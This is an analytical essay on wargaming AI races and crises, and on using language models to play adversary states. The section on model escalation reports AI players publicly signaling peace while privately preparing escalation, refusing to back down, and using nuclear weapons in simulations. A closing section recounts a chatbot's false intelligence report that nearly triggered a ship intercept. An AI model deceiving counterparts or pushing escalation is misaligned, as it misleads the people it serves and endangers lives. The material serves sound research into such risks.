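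The method has also spread to Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members facing a crisis involving AI. Like the American players, they practiced governing their own side.

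### Breakwater

RAND's Breakwater, from April 2026, is a two-player game for exploring preventive action under uncertainty. A player who is considering a preventive attack faces an opponent who is also making decisions and may expect the attack, which the Day After exercises leave out. In their RAND study of preventive attack, Burdette and Demelash instead used argument and scenarios to judge when leaders might attack.

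The most useful result from a game like this would be a comparison of what the players believed with what they did. If players who were ahead attacked more often than those who were behind, that would give some support to Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more tempted to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. It would also help to know how often players attacked because of a threat their rival never intended to make.

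### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a longer game in which teams play rival governments and companies. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began with a free-form exercise in 2017 and turned it into a structured game two years later. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

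Two of the four teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, such as Google or Baidu. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among AI technologies, some of which it can develop only after others. It can also take up to two other actions of its own invention. All the teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out what happens. The game tracks each team's budget and its "soft power", "hard power" and "cyber power".

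RAND's model of the race is also based on each side choosing without knowing the other's choice. But in Intelligence Rising, unlike in the model, players can invent policies that the designers didn't think of, and companies can pursue goals that their governments don't share. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that conflicts between company and national interests were a serious difficulty in the games.

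Players repeatedly raised international agreements and doubts about whether they would hold. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game. The facilitators came away thinking that AI races are destabilizing and that international cooperation is crucial to preventing a catastrophe. This fits the finding from game theory that rivals may both prefer restraint but struggle to trust each other to keep to it. Cybersecurity affects both that trust and the race itself, because a government that can break into its rival's laboratories may be able to check whether the rival is keeping an agreement, but can also steal what it finds.

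Players raced, but this is weak evidence that governments would. The designers built the game around a race, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so racing was an obvious choice from the start. The agreements are more interesting, because a team could invent only two actions per turn, and negotiating could mean giving up something else.

A government team that falls behind can use its hard power to threaten or attack the leader instead of trying to catch up, and this is the choice that matters most for the risk of preventive war. However, the published lessons come from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, who described patterns they had noticed over nearly four years. Their recollections are reasonable evidence that something happened repeatedly, but they can't reliably show how often governments that fell behind turned to force. To measure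 that, researchers would need a record of every game showing which team was behind, by how much, and what it did next. They would also need to know whether the same team used force when ahead, because some players may just have been aggressive.

### The CSIS experiment

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises, held in early 2023, that tested whether what people know about a rival's AI affects how they handle a crisis. The exercises focused on the AI that armed forces and intelligence agencies use to process information and support decisions, not on AGI. The 29 players across both exercises all had at least ten years' experience in national security.

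The players made decisions for Green State, an invented country with nuclear weapons. Its ally, Orange State, had a dispute at sea with Purple State, another nuclear power. CSIS used invented countries so that opinions about China or Russia would have less influence on the results. It randomly assigned players to two groups and gave both the same information, except that one group knew how much AI Purple State was using and the other knew only that it used AI.

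The exercise had three rounds. In the first, the players responded to a crisis short of war by choosing three actions from a list of 24, which included diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. In the second, Purple State fired about 40 cruise missiles at bases in Orange State. Half of the missiles got through, and the attack killed four of Green State's military advisers. In the third, Purple State attacked Green State itself, hitting satellites, early-warning radars and airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

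CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the kinds of action they chose in the first round or how forceful those actions were. The groups also didn't differ significantly in which parts of Purple State's military network they wanted to attack or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. More than 60 percent of players in each group combined different kinds of pressure. CSIS concluded that varying levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy.

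This conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested. The groups differed in whether they knew about Purple State's AI, not in how good that AI was. Nobody faced a rival that was far ahead, or one with no AI at all, and CSIS suggests adding such conditions in future. So the result is weak evidence of how leaders would react if they thought a rival's AI was about to give it a decisive advantage.

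The experiment was also too small to rule out a large effect. Even if 30 percent of the players in one group and 70 percent in the other had favored a forceful response, a standard statistical test with about 15 people in each group would miss the difference at least a third of the time.

CSIS did find one significant difference. In the third round, players who knew about Purple State's AI chose limited strikes meant to keep the war from growing. Those who didn't know responded more aggressively, though still without nuclear weapons, and argued that hitting harder would end the war. The first round showed a hint of a similar pattern. Players who didn't know chose medium-strength actions 60 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for players who knew, who chose the mildest actions more often.

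The difference in the third round could be due to chance. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, six independent comparisons have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result when there is no real effect. The result is still consistent with Robot Insurgency, where uncertainty about further attacks pushed players toward aggressive options. It also gives some support to Kreps's argument that rivals are safer when they can see more of each other's AI. The evidence is limited, but it seems likely that not knowing what a rival's AI can do makes people more willing to attack aggressively once a war has started.

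The players' discussions show that trying to reduce this uncertainty can be risky. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, though they realized that Purple State's software might not be able to distinguish this deployment from preparations for an attack. Some players expected Purple State to send forces of its own in response, but both groups decided that the information was worth the risk.

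Some players also worried that if they attacked Purple State's communications, its AI would stop getting new data and might advise its leaders based on an out-of-date picture of the war. CSIS warns more generally against blinding a nuclear rival, because that might trigger an automated launch system like Russia's Perimeter. An attack meant to slow the enemy down could therefore remove the information its leaders need to hold back.

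CSIS fixed Purple State's moves in advance without telling the players, so it escalated in each round whatever they did. Both groups therefore faced the same crisis, and CSIS could compare their choices fairly. But this also meant that restraint could never work. If knowing about Purple State's AI helped players to send clearer signals, the experiment couldn't show whether those signals would reduce escalation.

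Since then, researchers have begun using AI to play the adversary. In CSIS's July 2026 exercise *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group of members of Congress played Washington in a fictional crisis that began in the summer of 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) went further and used AI players in a game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate.

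### Who played the rival?

An exercise can provide direct evidence about a rival's choices only if someone makes those choices during play. Few exercises about AI meet this condition.

| Exercise | What people played | Who chose the rival's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | The US government | The script |
| Robot Insurgency | The US government | The script |
| CSIS experiment, 2023 | An invented nuclear power | The script |
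| Red Kraken | The US government | An AI agent |
| Breakwater | Both sides | The other player |
| Intelligence Rising | Two governments and two companies | The other teams |

Intelligence Rising and Breakwater are the only exercises in the table in which people play the rivals and can surprise each other. The person playing China won't necessarily choose as Xi would, and someone who has never worked in Chinese politics may play Beijing as an American would. But even an imperfect opponent can expose a bad assumption about how the other side will interpret a move. In the crisis simulation that Swaine helped organize, the American team thought it was showing restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If the Americans had played against a script that assumed China would recognize their restraint, they might not have discovered the misunderstanding.

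CSIS recommends unofficial exercises and dialogues on how rival states handle crises. It also thinks American and Chinese officials should discuss how automated military networks affect escalation before a crisis over Taiwan. Exercises with players from both countries would at least let each side hear how the other explains its reactions. Chinese players with ties to their government would have reason to hide its real plans, but might still reveal which American moves they would find hardest to interpret.

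The exercises in which everyone played the US government are more useful to Beijing, because Washington is its rival. Only about a third of the players in Robot Insurgency were current or former officials, and none was the president, so a Chinese analyst shouldn't treat their advice as a forecast of what Washington would do. But their advice suggests that after a large, unexplained cyberattack, much would depend on whether Washington blamed China in the first few days. If China were innocent, its leaders would have good reason to help the Americans find the real culprit quickly, even if that meant revealing something about China's own networks.

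## How far can an exercise show what a real adversary would do?

If the Chinese team in a wargame sabotages an American laboratory, this shows that a few people chose sabotage after reading a particular briefing. How much it shows about what Xi Jinping would do depends on who the players were, what the rules let them do and why the game was held. Organizers have four main purposes, and each needs its own test.

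- Prediction: the adversary later does what the players did, and the game gets this right more often than cheaper methods of forecasting.
- Exploration: players come up with an option or a problem that nobody had considered, whether or not it ever arises.
- Training: the players make better decisions afterward.
- Exposing assumptions: planners discover that their plan depends on a belief that an informed opponent doesn't share.

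Researchers have long disagreed about whether wargames can predict the future. In the 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists each built their own political wargame. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes their dispute as one over whether international politics was a science that quantitative games could predict or an art that called for judgment. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* says that games cannot predict the future, but adds that most analysts can't either. Three famous American games seem to be exceptions.

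### The Navy's games against Japan

The US Naval War College began using wargames in the 1880s, borrowing from the Prussian army's Kriegsspiel. Between the world wars, its students repeatedly played wargames against Japan. In 1960 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, told students at the college that officers had played the war in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise" except kamikaze attacks.

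This is weak evidence that games can predict a war. Nimitz was speaking 15 years after the war and, as the magazine Sea History (2020) notes, playing to his audience. The attack on Pearl Harbor had surprised the American commanders there. If officers play a war in enough different ways, one of the games is likely to resemble what happens, so a fair test would also count the games that turned out wrong.

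There is better evidence that the games trained officers and exposed assumptions. Norman Friedman, a naval historian writing for the Hoover Institution, reports that an evaluator's comments on the 1933 game led the head of the Navy to revise the plan for a Pacific war, and that the Navy carried out the revised plan successfully from 1943 to 1945. The games also taught officers who weren't aviators what aircraft could do, including Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist who later commanded carriers at the Battle of Midway. Friedman contrasts this with Britain's naval college, whose students heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game. But the two navies differed in other ways too. For most of the period, for example, Britain's air force controlled its navy's aircraft.

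Another essay from the Hoover Institution calls the usual story a myth. Navy leaders often dismissed the games, whose influence came later through the students who had played them. Those students learned mostly about ships, aircraft and distances, and much less about what Japan's leaders would decide.

### The Sigma games

The Pentagon ran the Sigma games from 1962 to 1967 to test whether the United States could win in Vietnam by bombing or by fighting a limited war. Schneider and Ganz (2024) find in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the answer was no every time, even though the scenarios, rules and players changed. The team playing the communist side in 1962 said it aimed to win "even though it might take years", while the American side seemed to want only to avoid losing.

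In a 1964 war game, General Earle Wheeler, then the army's chief of staff, led the team playing North Vietnam. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, recalled that the team responded to American bombing by sending more troops south, according to *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*. North Vietnam did much the same in the real war.

Of the three cases, Sigma offers the best evidence that an exercise predicted an adversary's behavior, because the games kept producing the same result despite so many changes. But umpires decided how much damage the bombing did, so the results may have matched partly because the people running the games shared doubts about air power. General Curtis LeMay complained that the games gave air power too little weight. He was wrong about Vietnam, but the games alone could not have proved it.

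The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting the dates the United States would start bombing and land marines at Da Nang. Those were American decisions, and some of the players were officials who helped make them, so the matching dates are better evidence of American plans than of Hanoi's.

CIA director John McCone and Undersecretary of State George Ball both wrote that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing, and Ball cited one of them in a letter opposing air attacks on North Vietnam. But Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to President Johnson.

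### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 several hundred American officials and officers began Proud Prophet, a secret war game simulating a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the country's top general made the American decisions through stand-ins, so the other players wouldn't know they were involved. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* describes how the war escalated. The Soviet side used biological and then chemical weapons, and when its army began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear shells. The Soviet side replied in kind. The two sides explained themselves over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. The game ended in all-out nuclear war and half a billion simulated deaths.

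*Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) repeats a common claim that the game helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The claim rests mainly on the recollections of Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, and Phillip Karber, who helped create it. According to Bracken, Weinberger and the general immediately abandoned several strategic concepts, including early use of nuclear weapons. The Defense Department has released the official report with heavy deletions, and its findings remain secret. The claim is plausible because the people who could change the plans were playing. But President Reagan had already said in 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war, so policy might have moved in that direction anyway.

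In the war game that War Room discusses, Americans played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. When that side refused to stop after limited strikes, the game revealed a disagreement between American planners and American specialists on the Soviet Union. War Room takes the refusal as a sign that the Americans had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, but only Soviet evidence could show which group was right. The disagreement was still worth finding, because NATO's plan depended on the planners being right.

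### A direct test of prediction

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, has tested whether role-playing can predict real decisions. His main experiment, reported in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), used six real disputes that participants were unlikely to recognize, including a nurses' strike and a fight over pay in American football. Some participants read a description and picked the likeliest decision from a list. Others played the people involved and negotiated for up to about an hour, and Green counted the group's decision as its forecast. He also asked game theorists to predict the decisions. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) repeated the comparison with eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research.

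| Method | Correct, six conflicts | Correct, eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 28% | 32% |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% |
| Role-playing | 64% | 62% |

In the first study, guessing at random would have been right 27 percent of the time. Most of the role-players were students with no special knowledge of the disputes, so their advantage probably came from having to deal with a live opponent. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) recommend this kind of interaction over asking people to imagine themselves in each party's position.

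These are the best results for role-playing as a forecasting method, but they don't transfer easily to predicting Beijing's decisions. None of the six disputes was between states. The players chose from a short list that always included the right answer, while nobody can list everything Xi might do. A student in New Zealand also knows more about how a nurse or a manager thinks than most Americans know about how the Politburo thinks. Even under these favorable conditions, more than a third of the forecasts were wrong.

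### Why players may not act like the adversary

An American playing a Chinese leader may play a caricature. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, warn that players who recognize a real country act out what they already believe about it. Inventing countries doesn't fully solve this, because players in their game SIGNAL treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia even though nothing labeled it that way. Rank is also a problem, because a colonel or an even more junior officer often plays a senior civilian leader, according to Anderson (2022) in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*.

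Players also know that nobody will die. In SIGNAL, three players compete online for resources and territory, and two of them have nuclear weapons. Results in *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) imply that someone used a nuclear weapon in about 73 percent of games. No government has done so in war since 1945. Some players may have fired because the game was about to end and nobody could retaliate, but the figure is still about 63 percent excluding the last round. SIGNAL therefore can't indicate how likely a real nuclear war is. It might still show whether a new weapon makes nuclear use more or less likely, if low stakes affect every game about equally.

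Scripts distort exercises in a different way. CSIS points out that designers tend to choose the most frightening version of the enemy, so that "all roads lead to war". If a game opens with China fully mobilized and committed to invading Taiwan, the players can't discover whether China would have chosen to invade.

Sponsors can also influence the result. Historians cited by the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) think that Japan's naval planners had become overconfident by the spring of 1942, when they rehearsed the attack on Midway. According to an account by two Japanese officers, an umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two of Japan's carriers. The admiral in charge reduced the number of hits, which saved one carrier, and later let the other return to the game. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle. The umpire had rolled dice, so his ruling was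 hardly a forecast, but overruling him stopped the planners from considering what they would do if American bombers did sink two carriers.

Modern sponsors can get the answer they want less openly, such as by choosing the scenario or not publishing the report. CSIS complains that it is often unclear who paid for a game, and that most reports give too little detail about methods for anyone to repeat the game.

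### Experimental wargaming

In an experimental wargame, researchers run the same game many times and randomly choose which runs include a particular factor. If the runs with that factor turn out differently, and there are enough runs to make luck an unlikely explanation, the factor is probably the cause. This method addresses the problem of few runs. It also partly addresses the problems with scripts and sponsors, because every group faces the same script and researchers can commit to a method of analysis before seeing the results.

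Reddie and Goldblum used SIGNAL to test whether low-yield and other specialized nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. The two nuclear players had only large weapons in 209 games and both types in 216. The extra weapons made almost no difference to how often players used nuclear weapons. But in a survey using similar scenarios, the extra weapons did make nuclear use significantly more likely. People may choose differently when an opponent can hit back, or 425 games may be too few to detect the effect, since the true difference could still be as large as about 9 percentage points.

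In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a game in which 580 players formed 115 teams, and each team acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear power. They told each team, at random, that it could hack its rival's nuclear command system, that its own system was vulnerable, both or neither. Fear of being hacked didn't make teams rush to use nuclear weapons, but it did encourage some to let junior commanders or automated systems launch them. The ability to hack the rival was more dangerous, because overconfidence led teams to attack its nuclear forces.

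This may be compatible with the CSIS experiment, even though players there fought more aggressively when they knew less about a rival's AI. A government can be unsure of its rival's abilities and too sure of its own, and both could make it more aggressive. With AI, for example, a leader might be too confident that a new model has found all the enemy's submarines.

Random assignment can't make American players think like Chinese leaders. In Schneider's game, the rival's moves followed a script, and nothing the players did in one scenario changed the next. Reddie and colleagues see these limits as part of a trade-off between realism, engaging play and usefulness for analysis. A live opponent and a wide choice of actions make a game more realistic, but they also make the results more varied, so researchers need more games to find a pattern. Researchers can at least use real countries. *Human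 vs. Machine* (2024) describes a crisis game between the United States and China that randomly varies an AI weapon's accuracy and its crew's training.

### Does knowing the adversary change how people play?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly, though it matters a great deal for games about China. The closest evidence is about general expertise. Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences overall between SIGNAL games with more and fewer expert players. However, games with more players from national security jobs were more likely to involve large nuclear weapons, and players who said they knew about nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to use nuclear weapons first. The study made so many comparisons that either result could be due to chance.

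Experts don't seem to forecast well without a game either. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. The experts did little better than the novices, neither group did much better than guessing, and more experience didn't help. But findings about specialists in labor disputes or conflict in general may not apply to specialists on the Chinese Communist Party.

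Jacquelyn Schneider is running games around the world to compare how people from different countries and cultures respond to a crisis, according to the Hoover Institution. If Chinese and American players made different choices in the same position, any game in which Americans play both sides would have a serious mirror-imaging problem. Researchers would have to match the players by age and profession, since a Chinese professor and an American colonel might differ for reasons unrelated to nationality. A better experiment would randomly assign the Chinese side to China specialists in some games and to other officials in the rest. If the two groups played alike, organizers could worry less about whom to recruit.

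### What a useful game needs

At least two separate teams should play Red, the adversary, in different runs of the same game. One should consist of people who read Chinese and have studied how the Party makes decisions. Another should include Chinese scholars or former officials, if any will take part. The imitation Kremlin that Kent described shows that specialists can all be wrong in the same way, so disagreement between Red teams is itself a finding. Red should also be free to do things the sponsor hasn't planned for, and the sponsor shouldn't be able to overrule the umpires.

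Before play, organizers should record who paid for the game, what the sponsor expects and what each player believes about the rival. During play, they should record every order, the reasons for it and every umpire's ruling, including reversed ones. Afterward, they should ask each side what it thought the other was doing. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes this debriefing as essential because much of a game's value lies in how and why people made their decisions, especially when it is played only once or twice.

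The number of runs needed depends on the claim. The last three rows of the table are based on two groups of equal size and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

| Claim | Games needed |
|---|---|
| Players can misread a certain signal | 1 in which they do |
| Players choose to strike in fewer than one game in ten | 29 in a row without a strike |
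| A factor raises the share of games with a strike from 30% to 70% | About 50 |
| A factor raises it from 30% to 50% | About 190 |
| A factor raises it from 70% to 75% | About 2,500 |

Each team counts as one observation, however many people are in it, because teammates influence one another. RAND's six runs of Two Moonshots can therefore show that a disagreement can arise among American advisers, but they are too few to show how common it would be. The results also apply only to people like those who played. If every Red player has the same mistaken idea of Xi, running more games will make the results more precise without correcting the mistake.

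## Can AI models stand in for the adversary?

A language model can play the same crisis hundreds of times in less time than it takes to recruit a dozen officials for one afternoon. Models could therefore help with wargaming's shortage of repeated runs, and researchers have already had them play Russia, China and several invented nuclear powers. But more runs help only if the model portrays the state accurately, and so far few researchers have checked whether it does.

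### How a model plays a state

Organizers have a language model play a state by giving it text to read. They start by describing the government it represents, including what that government wants and fears. They may add documents, such as military doctrine or records of past operations. Then they explain what moves the model can make, which it either picks from a menu or describes in its own words. A referee, either a person or a second model, decides what each move achieves, and the organizers feed the result back at the start of the next turn.

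Snow Globe, a system built by In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for the US intelligence agencies, uses AI models to run wargames. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, explains that the models can play allies or enemies, invent new events in response to players' moves and judge the results. The system can also run a whole game without people. Automated refereeing risks leaving shared assumptions unchallenged. If a model playing China predicts that a blockade will frighten Washington, and a referee built on the same model makes the same prediction, the blockade will work in the game and nobody will be there to object.

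The Snow Globe team based characters on historical foreign leaders, using public information from sites such as Wikipedia, and found that the characters can significantly change how a game goes. The choice of model also matters. Mistral 7B, a small model, often drifted toward negotiation even when this was out of character, while the larger GPT-3.5 did so less.

### An AI-played Russia in the Arctic

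In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defense attachés and senior military representatives (Wolfe, *Playing the Adversary*, 2026). In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort has anchored near the Arctic islands of Svalbard, in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. The players had five turns, covering about 24 hours, to decide how to respond.

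The organizers used ChatGPT 4.0, which newer models had already surpassed. Their instructions gave numerical weights to Russia's priorities and to institutions such as the defense and foreign ministries, with Putin's regime weighted most heavily. The instructions also included a penalty for escalation, calculated as the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. Each turn, the model had to produce a single national decision with a short rationale.

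A made-up example shows how much such a penalty can matter. Suppose that sending armed coast guard ships is worth 7 points to Russia and making a nuclear threat is worth 9. The three risks are 3, 2 and 1 for the ships, and 8, 9 and 4 for the threat. Averaging them gives penalties of 2 and 7, so the ships win by 5 points to 2. A change in the designer's opinion of Russia is enough to reverse this result. If the designer halves both penalties and gives the threat an extra point for avoiding humiliation, the threat wins by 6.5 to 6.

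When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI playing Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard ships and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged media footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. At another point it invented a legal justification for its presence that was baseless but plausible enough that the attachés argued over how to answer it. The attachés and a group of outside experts on Russia found this mixture of pressure and deniability realistic.

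They found its temperament less convincing. The AI-played Russia never made a nuclear threat, never used a private channel between heads of state and never reacted out of proportion. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no obvious Russian aim. It also kept adding pressure in small steps whatever NATO did. The instructions raised a ministry's weight by 0.1 after certain events, such as NATO's use of force, but Wolfe found this was too little to change the AI's behavior much.

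The game shows that a model whose instructions penalize escalation can find many other ways to apply pressure. Because of those instructions, it can't show that Russia would stay below the threshold of war. No human team played Russia in the same scenario, so there is no way to tell whether the specialists would have found people more convincing.

### An AI-played Beijing

CSIS gave the AI agent in Red Kraken much more to read, including Chinese doctrine, more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, and studies of cyber strategy. It also gave the agent a second agent that predicted American moves. The members of Congress played one game of three moves against it on July 21, 2026. In the scenario, China is using a military exercise to quarantine Taiwan and wants to delay American reinforcements. Each side divided tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railroads,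 and five involved newer AI systems, such as software that plans shipments. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

The agent first attacked West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then attacked the ports again, along with the technology companies that connect shippers, terminals and the military. In its last move, it attacked AI-enabled logistics software that the Americans had left undefended and corrupted the data they needed to schedule cargo.

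CSIS concludes that the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but reports no test of this. Some of the attacks resembled real ones, such as a Chinese group's attempts to get into technology suppliers, which Microsoft described in 2025. But the agent had been given records of past Chinese operations, so some resemblance was to be expected. The agent also moved to whatever the defender had left unguarded, as any competent attacker would. A simple check would be to replay the game with an agent that had no special material on China. If it chose the same targets, the doctrine and the 150 operations would have added little. The scenario also assumed that Beijing would attack, so the game provides no evidence about whether it would.

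### Do models escalate too readily?

The worry that AI models escalate conflicts goes back to January 2024, when Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had five models each play eight invented countries for 14 turns, with 27 possible actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. These models are now obsolete, so the study is limited evidence of how current models behave.

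Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

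The models sometimes signaled peaceful intentions while preparing to escalate. They responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. No model ever gave in or withdrew, even under acute pressure, although some reduced the level of violence. League and Dawson cite Payne's finding that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games.

That is very different from the real record, in which Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. It is closer to how people play SIGNAL, the online wargame for human players, where someone used a nuclear weapon in about 73 percent of games. The two games are too different to compare closely, but games probably make nuclear war easier to choose, whoever is playing. All of Payne's games also ended with a winner, while many real crises end in a compromise.

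Deadlines greatly changed how often the models won. Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none of four without a deadline and six of eight with one. Real leaders respond to deadlines too, as Japan's did in 1941 when their oil was running out. But the two models' results changed in opposite directions, and the tournament doesn't show which of them, if either, responds more like Xi Jinping would.

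League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets. In their first version of a border crisis, the AI players set their own aims and avoided war, though they made some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided both war and demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only in the third, where Red's instructions were to settle the dispute on its own terms. Panda and Reddie had blamed the models' training text, which they think contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. Both explanations could be right, because an instruction to win might bring out the coercive reasoning that a model has learned.

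League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each version can't settle this. Their game also differed from Payne's because it set no goals at first and let players write their own moves, and they don't know which difference mattered. Researchers could find out by testing four versions of the game, with or without a set goal and with moves either chosen from a menu or written by the players. About 25 games of each version would probably be enough to detect a rise in nuclear use from 30 to 70 percent between any two of them. Testing the other explanation would require a model with extra training on crises that ended peacefully.

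If the goal turns out to drive escalation, that will be a serious problem for anyone using a model to predict Beijing's decisions. One of the main things an analyst wants to know is whether Xi is determined to settle a dispute on his own terms, and the organizers would have to assume an answer before the game began.

### Models compared with experts

Few of these tests compared the model with anything outside the game.

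| Test | Games | What the AI played | Check on realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic game | 1 | Russia | Opinions of attachés and Russia specialists |
| Red Kraken | 1 | China | None reported |
| Payne's tournament | 21 | Both of two invented powers | Comparison with theories of strategy |
| League and Dawson's game | A few of each version | Both of two invented powers | None reported |
| *Human vs. Machine* | Many | Teams of American advisers | Comparison with 214 human experts |

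*Human vs. Machine*, by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, is the best evidence on realism because it gave 214 national security experts and AI models the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Their choices broadly agreed with the experts' but differed significantly on individual actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Payne summarizes the study as finding models significantly more aggressive than people, which leaves out the broad agreement.

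The models were bad at representing different kinds of people. It made no significant difference whether the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. When the models simulated a discussion among team members before deciding, the discussion showed what the study calls "farcical harmony".

Newer models may do better, since Brennan and colleagues found that larger ones often capture a character's nuances more faithfully. But the human players in the Stanford game took the American side, so the study tested whether models decide like American experts, not whether they can play China's leaders. Chinese officials would be a better standard of comparison, though they might not act in a game as they would in reality.

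### What a coherent opponent leaves out

According to Wolfe, the AI-played Russia was probably so reasonable because the instructions rewarded caution and because models trained on a broad range of text tend to produce rationalized, consensus-style answers. The instructions also described Russia as an institution rather than a regime. They mentioned a coordinated apparatus under Putin, but not how he makes decisions, how much risk he accepts or what might provoke him. The specialists thought that avoiding humiliation often matters more to Russia's leaders than material gains and losses.

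This setup matched the first of Allison's three models of government, in which a single actor weighs costs and benefits. The ministries appeared only as weights and one-line summaries of their views. In a real government, an organization's habits can spoil its leader's plan, as the Soviet missile crews' habits did in Cuba. In a setup like this one, a sensible AI playing Khrushchev would have ordered the crews to hide their sites, and the simulated crews would have done it.

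A simulation of whether Beijing would sabotage an American AI laboratory would have the same problem, because a model that has to give one national decision per turn can leave out any resistance from spies or economic officials. Separate models could play these officials, each with different information and interests, but the Stanford results suggest that they might agree too easily. Payne's random accidents are a simple way to add some friction.

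Wolfe recommends giving the model a profile of the leader's risk tolerance and personal triggers, and letting that profile override the ordinary calculation. This would probably make the simulated adversary more lifelike, but the designer has to decide how strongly Xi or Putin reacts to humiliation, and outsiders have little evidence about that. If the designer guesses wrong, the adversary will be more persuasive but no more accurate. A model can process more text about Xi than any analyst could read, but much of that text is the same speeches and official summaries from which analysts already draw opposite conclusions.

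Testing models on past crises is also difficult, because their training text may include how the crises ended. This could affect the 496 past geopolitical crises in the collection that In-Q-Tel has connected to Snow Globe. A fairer test would have models predict decisions that nobody has made yet, such as how Beijing will respond to the next American export control, and score the predictions the way researchers score human forecasters.

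### The false report about a Chinese ship

A model can mislead a government about a rival even when it isn't playing that rival. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report that AI had helped to produce circulated in the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, September 18, 2026).

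Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military had planned to intercept the ship. According to passages reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and a third source said military planes were already in the air.

ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) explains how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the result in the format of an official intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the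 flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence.

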